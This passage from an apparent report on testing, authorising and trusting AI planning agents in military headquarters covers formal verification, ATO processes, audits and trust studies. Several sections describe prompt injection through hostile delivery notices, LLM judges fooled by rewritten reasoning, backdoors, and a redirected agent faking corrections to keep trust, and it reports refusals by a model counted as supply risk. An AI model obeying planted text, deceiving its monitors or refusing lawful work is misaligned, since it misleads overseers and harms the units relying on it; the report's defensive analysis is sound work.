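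| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Distorted messages, to see what changes | Structured message formats are still emerging |
| Investigators can trace an error through the group | Known faults planted at chosen points | Checks miss errors that are correctly formatted |
| Testers can detect new behaviour in the group | Monitoring of several measures over time | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

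No claim in the table is fully supported today. Richard and colleagues identify four kinds of claim that testers could defend once methods mature: claims about a limited mission, the correctness of the agent's whole path, constraints that software enforces, and measured variation between runs.

The easiest test to start with is probably measuring how much the planning agent's answers vary under identical conditions. Testers would give it the same supply problem many times, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record how much the routes and quantities differed. This would give them a baseline for judging later changes. If the agent's fuel estimate normally varies by 4 percent, a 3 percent shift after an update may not be due to the update.

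Developers of automated cars declare the conditions in which a car may drive, such as certain road types, speeds and weather, and then sample test scenarios from that range. A headquarters could similarly declare that its agent plans road convoys inside one country, using three named databases. But limiting a military mission this way is harder, because an enemy can deliberately create conditions outside the declared range.

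Judging the agent's whole path requires reading long records of its actions, so researchers often have another language model do it. In the first benchmark to test such judges against expert labels, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judge's false-positive rate rose by up to 90 percent. An enemy who can influence what the agent writes might therefore deceive the judge. Richard and colleagues recommend these judges for exploration and deciding what people should review first, but not for certification.

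The claims about correcting memory and testing groups of agents are further from being usable. Some of the evidence would also have to come from agents already in service. In one proposal, the headquarters keeps a frozen copy of the version that testers certified, runs a sample of live inputs through it, and compares its output with the working agent's. This would show how far the working agent had drifted from the certified version, but someone with authority would still have to decide how much drift makes the original test evidence invalid.

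The review covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It counts 240 practices described in those documents but does not measure how often or how well testers use them. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly inferred the weaknesses by comparing the methods with the properties of agents. Many of the remedies come from recent papers, and nobody has tried them in a military headquarters. Richard and colleagues also left supervisability out of the ten claims because testing it requires studies of human operators. Any safety case that depends on an officer catching the agent's mistakes therefore needs evidence that the review does not supply.

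### Readiness scales and the Air Force's advice

Defence officials already use a simpler summary of a technology's maturity, the Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (finished system proven in operations). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI system can reach level 7 with a successful prototype in an operational setting and still fail on data unlike its training data.

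The proposal includes five further criteria. Alignment means that the system acts in line with commanders' goals and rules. Justified confidence requires test evidence that it performs reliably, including under stress. Governance covers oversight, records and a way to shut the system down. Data readiness concerns the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and human readiness concerns the people who will use the system. A system must meet a minimum standard on every criterion, so excellent test scores would not make up for untrained operators.

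The gates could help a commander see where a system is weak, but Browne and Bailey do not set the pass marks. They would hold back a model that invented facts in 10 percent of trials, yet they leave decision-makers to judge what rate is acceptable. They would also allow urgent use of a system that only partly met a criterion, if officials knew about the shortfall and had a plan to manage it. That flexibility is realistic in war, but it could make the gates a formality.

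Browne and Bailey's proposal is also a poor substitute for a cyberworthiness finding. It includes red-teaming but has no separate gate for protecting the servers and weights. They wrote it for narrow systems with specific tasks, so it is harder to apply to a general model. For example, a headquarters that buys a commercial model usually can't inspect the training data, so it couldn't fully assess data readiness.

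The National Academies committee advised the Air Force to have red teams work closely with ordinary testers, and to research how much performance a model loses when engineers make it harder to attack. It also recommended applying "zero trust" to every AI system, which means that the network repeatedly checks the identity and permissions of each user, device and program, including those already inside it.

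In 2023 the committee considered many published attacks impractical because they required unimpeded access to the model, which the Air Force's normal protections would prevent. That may still be reasonable for an image recogniser inside an aircraft, but it no longer holds for the planning agent, which an enemy can attack just by getting a sentence into a contractor's delivery notice. The committee did acknowledge that attackers could develop an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it to the real target. It also warned that ordinary flaws in software and networks often matter more than attacks specific to AI, and the early problems with the Army's NGC2 network fit that warning.

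### Proving properties of the software around the model

Engineers can sometimes avoid the limits of sampling by using formal verification, in which they state a property in exact mathematical terms and prove that a program has it for every possible input. The method suits the conventional software that checks the planning agent's requests. A useful property to prove would be that no supply order leaves the headquarters without an officer's approval.

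Suppose the software allows or blocks an agent's request based only on three facts: which of five tools it would use, which of sixty destinations it names, and whether an officer has approved it. There are only 600 combinations, so a computer can check every one. For inputs with too many possible values to list, such as a quantity of any size, a proof can cover all the values at once. Either result holds for any hostile text, including text that uses a method no tester has imagined.

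Richard and colleagues describe a design that uses this approach. Before deployment, engineers write an explicit policy for what the agent may do and verify it formally. In service, software compares each proposed action with the policy before carrying it out. Most of the time-consuming work happens once, and each later check is quick.

However, the proof assumes that the program in service is the one the engineers verified, that the hardware and operating system run it correctly, and that the agent has no way around it. If an administrator later gives the agent a direct connection to the order system, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer protects the headquarters.

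Engineers also have to choose a property they can define. "The agent drafts good supply orders" has no exact mathematical meaning. An order can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, as in the earlier case of the false shell count. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend formal methods for the outer limits on an agent's behaviour. Some researchers have proposed a looser contract, which an agent satisfies if it meets a condition with at least a stated probability. If testers have to estimate that probability from trials, the 3/n limit applies again.

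Proofs about a model's own output exist only for restricted cases. The National Academies committee cites methods that guarantee an image recogniser will give the same classification whatever an attacker changes within a patch of limited size. These methods have tended to reduce accuracy and require a lot of computing, although newer versions do better. An equivalent for the planning agent is hard to imagine, because an enemy who controls a contractor's email can write the whole delivery notice rather than just a small part of it. A guarantee that small changes have no effect would also be undesirable, since changing "the bridge is open" to "the bridge is not open" should change the plan.

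## Who authorises use and when the authorisation expires

An official uses the test reports and proofs to decide whether the planning agent may run on the headquarters' network. By signing the formal approval, called an authority to operate (ATO), the official accepts the risk that remains after safeguards (the residual risk). An ATO has an expiry date, but a general AI system can change so much in service that the evidence for its approval is out of date long before then.

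### From application to signature

American federal law makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting the agency's systems. The Department of War's chief information officer delegates this authority to the services and combatant commands, which assign authorising officials to particular missions or technologies. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote the memo on the Army's NGC2 prototype, was one of these officials.

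*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) follows an imaginary programme manager who needs approval for a swarm of AI-enabled drones. An application for the planning agent would go through the same steps. The programme office first rates the sensitivity of the information the agent will handle, which determines how strict the security requirements are. It then selects controls (individual safeguards such as encryption or limits on who can log in) from a federal catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred. The office and its contractors put the controls in place and submit evidence, including scan results, access policies and descriptions of procedures.

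An assessor checks the package and reports the remaining risks. The assessor may be a contractor, but only a government official can accept the risk. That official is often a general or a civilian of similar rank, and can reject the system, approve it for up to three years, or approve it with conditions. Any unresolved weaknesses go into a "plan of action and milestones", which lists what the programme must fix and by when. For the planning agent, the official might approve six months' use on condition that contractors' reports stay blocked until testers have checked a new filter.

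An ATO covers specific people, processes and technology doing a specific job, so a second unit that uses the same software for different work generally needs its own. A cyberworthiness finding is similarly specific, but the evidence for an ATO is often weaker. Carroll reports that assessments range from a telephone call to a physical audit, and that few assessors understand the software, the threats and the mission equally well. An official with hundreds of systems to consider may then treat a complete and familiar-looking package as a sign of good security.

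### How the Pentagon's guide treats a model

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer", the computers and software that host it. Only the infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate (ATO). The model goes through a lighter process called Assess Only, in which a team examines its source, its training background and the results of scans and security tests. The team then adds this evidence to the infrastructure's authorisation package.

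Adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization". The authorising official makes the final decision, and the system should get a new authorisation if its risk has changed.

This saves officials from reassessing the same servers every time a model changes. But the planning agent's resistance to hostile reports depends heavily on the model. If administrators replaced one of the most resistant models on Gray Swan's tracker with one of the least resistant, the servers, accounts and network connections would stay the same. The swap would lead to a new decision only if the assessment team measured the difference in resistance and the official treated it as a change in risk.

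The guide includes some safeguards against this. Teams should scan the system whenever they add a model and review its controls at least once a year. If they cannot fix a serious flaw found in a scan, the official must refuse authorisation or justify the risk in writing. But the guide sets no pass mark for a model, stating that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer", and the services may apply its advice in their own way. The guide also does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation.

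Under the guide, authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although they should consider performance figures when making decisions. That division of responsibility is hard to maintain for an agent. If a hostile delivery notice makes the planning agent send ammunition to the wrong depot, the error is a failure of both performance and security.

### Continuous authorisation and borrowed approvals

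An ordinary ATO covers the system as it was when the official signed. Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the process a team uses to build, test and monitor its software. New versions that pass the automated checks can then enter service without another decision. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began working this way in 2018. The department's 2024 criteria require continuous monitoring, active cyber defence and modern development practices. Carroll points out that continuous authorisation speeds up updates but does not make the first ATO easier to obtain.

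The automated checks for the planning agent could run several thousand hostile reports against every new model. Testers would have to keep adding new attacks, since a fixed set goes out of date. Carroll recommends automated AI red teams that attack systems throughout their service life, but warns that they can be inaccurate and that people may rely on them too readily. When the Pentagon issued its guide, officials were still working out the criteria for continuous authorisation of AI systems.

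Officials can also reuse each other's work through reciprocity, in which one organisation accepts another's security assessment. A second supply headquarters with the same agent, databases and sources of text could reuse most of the first one's evidence. A headquarters that also lets the agent read allied messages would need new tests of that route. The guide asks officials to check that the existing evidence is sufficient for the new use.

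Reciprocity often fails for less technical reasons. In Carroll's drone example, an Army official struggles with the format of an Air Force package, prioritises different controls and declines to rely on the assessment. The programme manager therefore starts a new package, even though the two units would use the drones in similar ways. Systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence data also need approval from the intelligence agencies, which have their own requirements.

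In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaces its old approval framework. It blamed the old framework's "static checklists and manual processes" for leaving systems vulnerable and slowing delivery. The new framework has a five-phase lifecycle and ten core principles, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The principles include automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity, a focus on the most critical controls, and cyber survivability, the term Joiner used in Australia.

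Continuous monitoring suits general AI better than a check every three years, but its value depends on what the software monitors. A dashboard could show that every server is patched and every account is in order while the agent follows a false rule in its memory. Carroll considers it too early to judge the construct's results, and expects the clearest benefits for cloud software that fits existing government platforms. It is not yet clear whether the construct will help advanced AI on equipment in the field.

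### How authorisation failed in Australian Defence

A 2024 report on Australian Defence by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) provides the most detailed public evidence of how authorisation fails in practice. The auditors examined Defence's records, spoke to officials and analysed data from the software Defence uses to manage authorisations. They also studied five systems closely, one each from the army, the navy, the air force and two central groups. They excluded Top Secret systems, which the Australian Signals Directorate authorises.

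Of the systems recorded at the end of July 2024, 26 percent had an expired authorisation and 21 percent had none. Another 41 percent were waiting for a first or renewed authorisation. Only 12 percent were listed as "active", and nearly a third of those had passed their expiry date. The authorisation for the management software itself had expired in March 2023.

For 85 percent of the systems with an expired authorisation or none, the record did not state whether the system was still in use, so these figures do not show that half of Defence's working systems lacked approval. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the records covered only about 5 percent of the information systems that Defence's inventory had identified as needing authorisation. Defence could not manage expiry dates for the systems missing from its records.

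The navy issued a cyberworthiness policy in August 2022 that required an audit of each capability at least every two years. It gave ANAO seven of the resulting reports. All seven found deficiencies in the authorisation documents, and five identified unauthorised systems, but three stated that the navy should not delay or prevent the capability's release. Less than 1 percent of the navy's installed maritime systems had accreditation or a cyberworthiness management plan, according to an internal minute from October 2023. By March 2024 the navy was developing a cyber evaluation and management tool, apparently the toolkit that Fowler and colleagues describe.

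The case studies show how a risk rating can improve without new evidence. In 2016, testers found weak passwords and shared administrator accounts in an army workforce system, and concluded that the system posed an "Extreme risk to Defence information". Assessors rated the risk high in 2017 and asked for a second vulnerability test, which nobody carried out. In 2018 they lowered the rating to moderate, relying on documents from 2016 and listing no new safeguards. The system also ran without authorisation for more than eight months that year. By 2022 the rating was low, and the system received a three-year authorisation.

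An air force system for exchanging data received four provisional authorisations in a row. Assessors had at first advised against approving one component because they lacked evidence about its security. A second brief, two months later, described the operational impact of leaving the component out and gave a lower risk rating for including it, although the evidence was still missing. Later approvals required a further check that the safeguards worked. Defence never did the check because it did not carry the requirement over when it moved its records to new software. In November 2022 the system was nevertheless rated low risk and approved for three years.

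In Australia, the seniority of the authorising officer depends on the assessed risk, so an unjustified low rating can let a more junior officer sign the authorisation. For all five systems, Defence could not show that anyone had checked whether the safeguards were in place and working.

Defence agreed to all eight of ANAO's recommendations, which covered its policies, training, records, reporting and monitoring. It promised ministers at least an annual update and said it was already reviewing its authorisation framework. A version released in May 2024 had made failure to carry out a system's remediation plan a reason to reauthorise the system. ANAO did not check whether Defence had implemented such improvements properly.

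### Which changes should trigger new tests

General AI would strain a process like this more because it changes faster than most military software. Defence took an average of 285 days to process an authorisation in the year to September 2021. If a supplier released a new model every two months, four new versions would appear while the planning agent's application was waiting, and about 18 more would appear during a three-year authorisation.

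The agent can also change without a new model. The table below sets out one way to decide what testers should repeat.

| Change | Why the old results may not apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, including a fallback model | Models differ widely in resistance and may have different backdoors | All attacks on the agent, backdoor scans and ordinary planning tasks |
| New standing instructions or filter settings | Different wording can change which text the model follows | Attacks on the affected tasks, plus a sample of the others |
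| New tool, permission or data source | Outsiders may have a new way in, and a redirected agent can do more harm | The permission rules and every route through the new connection |
| Accumulated memory | Saved notes can change later drafts | Attacks on a copy of the current memory, at regular intervals |
| Newly discovered attack | The original testers never tried it | The attack and variations on it, as soon as possible |
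| New mission or less human review | The same error can cause more harm | The whole assurance case, at the standard for the new use |

Australian policy already requires reauthorisation after events such as a cyber incident, a change to the system's architecture, a new threat or a change in the system's risk profile. These triggers could cover every row, but someone has to notice the change, and Defence told ANAO that system owners did not have enough automated tools to do so. American programmes must report "significant" changes, but Carroll found that the rules do not define the word precisely. A programme manager can install an update and risk an objection later, or leave users without it for months while waiting for a decision.

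Software could enforce some of the triggers. The planning agent's server could load only models whose fingerprints are in the current authorisation, so an administrator could install an update only after the official had approved it. Memory is harder to handle this way because it changes every day. Testers could instead give the agent the same supply problems each week and investigate if its answers moved outside their normal range. This would catch gradual drift but not every false rule.

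A headquarters also needs to know about its supplier's changes. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued a contract clause on this in September 2026. The clause took effect on 19 October and applies to GSA purchases of language models that will receive or produce government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a model. If a provider decides to retire a model, the contractor must report the decision within five business days.

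Separate rules cover changes that reduce safety or performance. The draft version would have required notice within seven days if a change weakened safety features or made the model less truthful (Parker Poe, 2026). Such notice helps limit harm, but a headquarters that learned of the change only afterwards would already have been relying on out-of-date test results.

Thirty days would be enough for some of the planning agent's tests. At 200 automated attacks a day, testers would need 15 days to make the 3,000 attempts required to support a claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds. They would need almost two months for the 11,700 attempts in the earlier example of a long enemy campaign. Skilled testers inventing new attacks might need longer still. A military contract should therefore let the headquarters keep the old version until testing ends, which would also fit the president's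 requirement for government approval of material modifications. The supplier's notices would still not cover instructions, tools or memory that the headquarters had changed itself.

### The forced replacement of Anthropic's models

An authorised model can also become unavailable because of a legal or commercial dispute. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Department of War's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department feared that people could die if a model did not follow instructions during an operation.

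The two laws led to opposite rulings. The first defines supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage by an "adversary". In August a federal court in California found that the department had misused this law and had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. It issued a permanent injunction. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges concluded that the department issued the order because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

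The appeals court held, two to one, that a supplier could pose a risk without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

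Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that by then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, both of which are true of most commercial AI suppliers. Anthropic had also resolved the earlier refusals.

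Unexpected refusals are a legitimate concern for cyberworthiness, because a refusal can deprive a headquarters of its planning agent just as an attack can. It would be useful to run the same test on Claude and its replacements to measure how often each model refuses orders that the department considers lawful. The court decided only whether the department's judgement was reasonable, so its ruling is not evidence that Claude would fail more often than another model.

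Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the department can keep excluding Anthropic under the second law.

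By September, without waiting for the courts, the department had moved the work on Maven, Palantir's military data-analysis software, to other models. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary overseeing the move, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. These comments concern preference and speed, and little is publicly known about how officials tested the replacements against planted instructions or backdoors.

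Officials may have done thorough tests in secret, but under the Tailoring Guide they could have replaced the models without issuing new ATOs if they judged that the risk had not changed. The attack results for Claude would not have applied to ChatGPT or Grok, and the 30 September deadline for ending all use of Anthropic's products left limited time for new tests. A headquarters could prepare for a similar order by testing a second model before it needs one. It would also need a way to move its data elsewhere, which the new GSA clause requires contractors to support.

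### Reporting problems after approval

An authorising official can reconsider an approval only after learning that something has gone wrong. Civilian contractors under the GSA clause must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours of discovering it, then provide daily updates until they resolve it. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed reporting rules for large defence AI suppliers.

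Their bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department, subject to other conditions. These companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to model weights, and any past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that it was material.

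These reports would help the official learn of several events that trigger new tests. For example, if a supplier reported that a copy of the planning agent's model had been stolen, the official could restrict the agent before an enemy had much time to practise on the copy. But the $100 million threshold could exclude a small company that supplies an agent for a critical task. A supplier might also never hear about an attack on an isolated network, because only the headquarters would see the altered orders. The headquarters would therefore need its own duty to report and a way to warn other units that use the same model.

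The bill was still a proposal in October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a separate proposal for an AI incident and vulnerability programme. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-November the two chambers had still not agreed on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, so the reporting programme may have to wait until Congress resolves a much larger budget dispute.

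## How military users come to trust a system

An authority to operate lets a headquarters run the planning agent, but it does not determine how the planners treat the agent's drafts. They might sign every draft unread, or redo every order by hand and gain nothing from the agent.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude. A planner who trusts the agent expects it to help with the job, even though it might fail. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely how far it deserves reliance for a given use. Reliance is behaviour, such as signing a draft without checking the route. The three do not always go together. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) reports interviews with ten people in British defence and security. One of them, an analyst, said that a person can distrust a system while acknowledging that it is trustworthy.

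Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) gives an example of too much trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had time to examine the radar tracks and stop both engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system. Patriot also intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war, which encouraged their trust. Before the war, the Army had tested Patriot against tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated ones, but friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included.

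*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) shows the opposite error in an experiment with a simulated self-driving car. 37 drivers did word puzzles while the car drove itself along a motorway. As the car began to overtake, a demand for £200 in Bitcoin, addressed to the driver by name, appeared on its screen. The message had no effect on the automated driving, but nine of the 33 drivers whose data the software recorded took over the steering, and one of them crashed about four seconds after the message appeared.

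The drivers' average trust questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between drives with and without the ransom message. A headquarters that surveyed its planners but never checked what they did with the drafts could miss a similar change in reliance.

### Where trust comes from

Planners can come to trust the agent by using it, understanding how it works, being told by an authority that it is trustworthy, or training alongside it. The people Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed relied on these sources to different degrees. One described trust through the chain of command as "I trust something because I'm told to." More junior people tended to trust in this way, while pilots wanted to keep control themselves. Those in technical and intelligence work preferred to keep evaluating the system as they used it. Ten interviews cannot establish how common each attitude is, but they suggest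 that one briefing will not work equally well for everyone.

Razin and Alexander argue that explaining an AI system does not automatically improve trust in it. Users often judge an explanation by its presence rather than its quality, so a poor one can raise their trust without justification. They also think it is more important for operators to know what a system is for and when it will work than how it computes its answers. A planner, for example, gains more from knowing that contractors' notices are the agent's weak point than from knowing how a language model predicts text.

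Training together takes longer, but it gives a team time to see an adviser make mistakes as well as succeed. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 military cadets worked for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. Of these cadets, 21 had a human adviser and 41 had a robot.

A security finding mainly gives planners an authority's word on whether the agent is secure. It can also help them understand the agent if they can read the finding and it lists the conditions under which the agent is likely to fail. It gives them no experience with the agent, but they can gain some by taking part in a red-team exercise. Announcing only that the agent has passed would probably satisfy people who trust what they are told to trust, but would do little to win the pilots' trust.

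Lieutenant Colonel Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, proposes judging language models as commanders judge junior lieutenants, by their character, competence and control. Control means that people can understand, audit and override the model's output. The comparison gives officers a familiar set of questions, but it is a limited guide to security because a model, unlike a lieutenant, can start following orders hidden in a delivery notice, and its supplier can replace it overnight with a new version. Perry's ratings also draw on a public suite of tests for language models, so they describe a model before the headquarters has connected it to any databases or tools.

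### Why good experience can mislead

A simple model shows why experience is a poor guide to performance in war. Let r0 be the share of the agent's drafts that are right when nobody is attacking it, and r1 the share that are right when somebody is. Let q be the chance that the agent is under attack when it drafts an order. Then

reliability in war = (1 − q)r0 + q r1

Suppose q = 0.3, r0 = 0.98 and r1 = 0.40. The agent's reliability in war is

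0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.806

or about 81 percent. In peacetime, about 2 drafts in 100 were wrong. In war, about 19 are, nearly ten times as many.

The planners learn only about r0 from peacetime use. After 1,000 drafts, of which 980 were right, they can be fairly sure that r0 is between 97 and 99 percent. Another 10,000 drafts would narrow that range but would not help them estimate r1. *Trust in automated vehicles* makes a similar point about drivers, who learn when to trust a car from the range of situations they have seen it handle, not just from the time or distance they have travelled in it. A planner with five years of peacetime experience may therefore be more confident than a newcomer but no better at judging how the system will perform on the first day of a war.

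The agent is unlikely to warn the staff when conditions change. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks says that engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts. Those systems are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in. The staff would need some other way to tell that an attack had begun.

Suppose planners working by hand get 90 percent of orders right, whether or not anyone is attacking the agent. The agent does better than they do in peacetime but worse in the wartime example above, and the two are equal when q is about 14 percent. If the planners could recognise every attack and work by hand only while it lasted, they would get about 96 percent of orders right, which is better than either method alone. Calibrated trust therefore helps a great deal here, but only if the staff can detect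 attacks.

In the model, making the agent perfect in quiet conditions would raise its wartime reliability only from 81 to 82 percent, whereas doubling r1 to 0.80 would raise it to about 93 percent. Any estimate of r1 has to come from adversarial tests and is subject to their limits.

Improving r0 could even make r1 worse. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. An officer who checks ten drafts a day will find a fault about every five days if r0 is 98 percent, but about every fifty days if it is 99.8 percent. After weeks of finding nothing, the officer may start to skim. The headquarters would then catch fewer corrupted orders, even though the agent was no easier to attack.

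### How trust changes after a failure

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes the most relevant experiment on how a single failure affects trust. Sixty-five military participants and 64 civilians watched first-person videos of a house search in which a small drone scouted ahead and gave advice. On the first floor, the drone correctly warned them of an obstacle. On the second, it wrongly reported that the way was clear, and they met either a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. Participants rated their trust before the error, just after it, and after the drone's next piece of advice.

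Two civilian experiments also measured trust before participants had any experience of the system. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used a robot that delivered building materials and apologised with a sad face after it failed. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* tested displays that automated cars use to signal to pedestrians. The table gives average trust on each experiment's own scale.

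| System and users | Before any use | After it worked | After it failed | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting drone, soldiers | Not measured | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Scouting drone, civilians | Not measured | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Delivery robot | 65.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Car signals, pedestrians | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 | Not measured |

The soldiers regained about half of the trust they had lost and the civilians about a third, before anyone learned whether the drone's latest advice was right. The drone had apologized to half the participants and explained the fault to them. This significantly helped recovery among the civilians but not among the soldiers. In a later discussion, some soldiers said that "I was wrong" is normal in the military but "I am sorry" is not. In one of each participant's two searches, the drone also stated how certain it was. Soldiers trusted it slightly more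 when it did so (3.54 against 3.35), but stating its certainty did not significantly reduce the fall in trust after the error.

People who use language models seem less easily shaken. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, had affected their trust. No change was reported by 49 percent, a minor fall by 20 percent and a significant fall by 31 percent. Some of those in the last group had not known about hallucinations before the survey. Many of the others already trusted the model with only some tasks, so an error did not surprise them much. The respondents were describing their own attitudes, and none of them was planning supplies for a gun battery. Still, the results suggest that telling planners in advance how the agent fails could prevent some of the shock.

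When a system loses a user's trust, explaining what it did can also help. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot broke the trust of 38 participants in a game and explained itself to half of them. Average trust in that group returned almost to its earlier level, ending at 7.89, compared with 6.21 in the other group. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot kept its credibility best when it corrected its own error, because users took the correction as a sign of honesty. Even then, some users' trust remained below its starting level.

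Restoring users' trust in a system does not necessarily improve the system. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found that long explanations were best at restoring trust in a delivery robot after a failure, but that denying responsibility was best at preventing the loss of trust. A supplier could use either method to keep planners relying on an agent they should stop using. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should try to match it to the evidence.

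An enemy who controls the agent's output also controls its apologies, explanations and certainty figures. A redirected agent could report that it had found and corrected an error and was now 95 percent sure of the southern road. After a suspected attack, the explanation should therefore come from investigators who have examined the agent from outside.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

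Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard call trust "easily lost but not so easily regained", a common view among writers on the subject. The first half of the claim has reasonable support. The delivery robot's success raised average trust by 11.2 points, and its failure lowered trust by 19.5. Among the pedestrians, reliable signals raised trust by 0.57, and malfunctions lowered trust by 1.28. Part of this difference may come from the scales, because people who start above the midpoint have more room to fall than to rise.

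Users can be rational and still lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. The higher a system's success rate, the more a failure should count relative to a success. Suppose a planner has checked 50 drafts, found 49 of them right, and estimates that the agent is 98 percent reliable. One more good draft should raise that estimate by only 0.04 of a percentage point, but one bad draft should lower it by 1.9 points, about 49 times as much.

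The second half of the claim is weaker. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator and repeatedly asked them how much they trusted the automated car. Twice during a 15-minute drive, the car swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust immediately fell by an average of 31 percent among drivers who experienced the swerves early and 35 percent among those who experienced them late. The early group had enough driving time left for the study to track recovery, and their trust returned to its former level within minutes, though more slowly than it had fallen.

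The drivers' reliance on the car recovered faster than their trust in it. They watched the road more when the car swerved, and went back to their videos about as quickly once it drove normally again. A commander who waits for planners to report full confidence might therefore find that they have already gone back to signing drafts without reading them.

Military users may differ from these drivers, who risked only a smaller payment, and from the participants in all of these experiments, none of whom had lost a colleague because of the system.

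### When the cause is an attack

Recovery on that pattern makes sense after a passing fault, because each minute of normal driving is some evidence that the fault has gone. After an attack, a quiet period is much weaker evidence, because the enemy may be waiting, and good drafts in the meantime mostly give the planners more evidence about r0. If nobody has closed the route that the attacker used, it would be a mistake to trust the system fully again within a few days.

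Experiments on cyber attacks suggest that suspicion can also cause problems. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* put 32 air force officers through eight missions with an unmanned ground vehicle that might come under attack. Teams performed worse when the operator was more suspicious. This is a correlation, so harder missions may have caused both the suspicion and the poor results. The study also notes that forces normally train operators to trust their systems, which would leave operators with little practice at being suspicious in a useful way.

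The review *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* describes an experiment by Gontar and colleagues in which a cyber attack similarly increased airline pilots' workload, weakened their trust and led to more wrong decisions. The pilots responded to alarms as quickly as before. Pilots have a standard procedure for each technical fault, and an attacker who knows the procedures can fake a fault to make the crew do something harmful. Gontar and colleagues recommended training pilots to recognise and deal with attacks.

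Distrust can also spread to equipment that is working properly. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, reports on research into how one unreliable drone can lower pilots' trust in the others, although experienced pilots could tell which drones were reliable. Supply headquarters would face a harder judgement if they heard that an agent elsewhere had been compromised. They would be right to trust their own agent less if it runs the same model with the same weakness, but perhaps not if the cause was a stolen password at one site.

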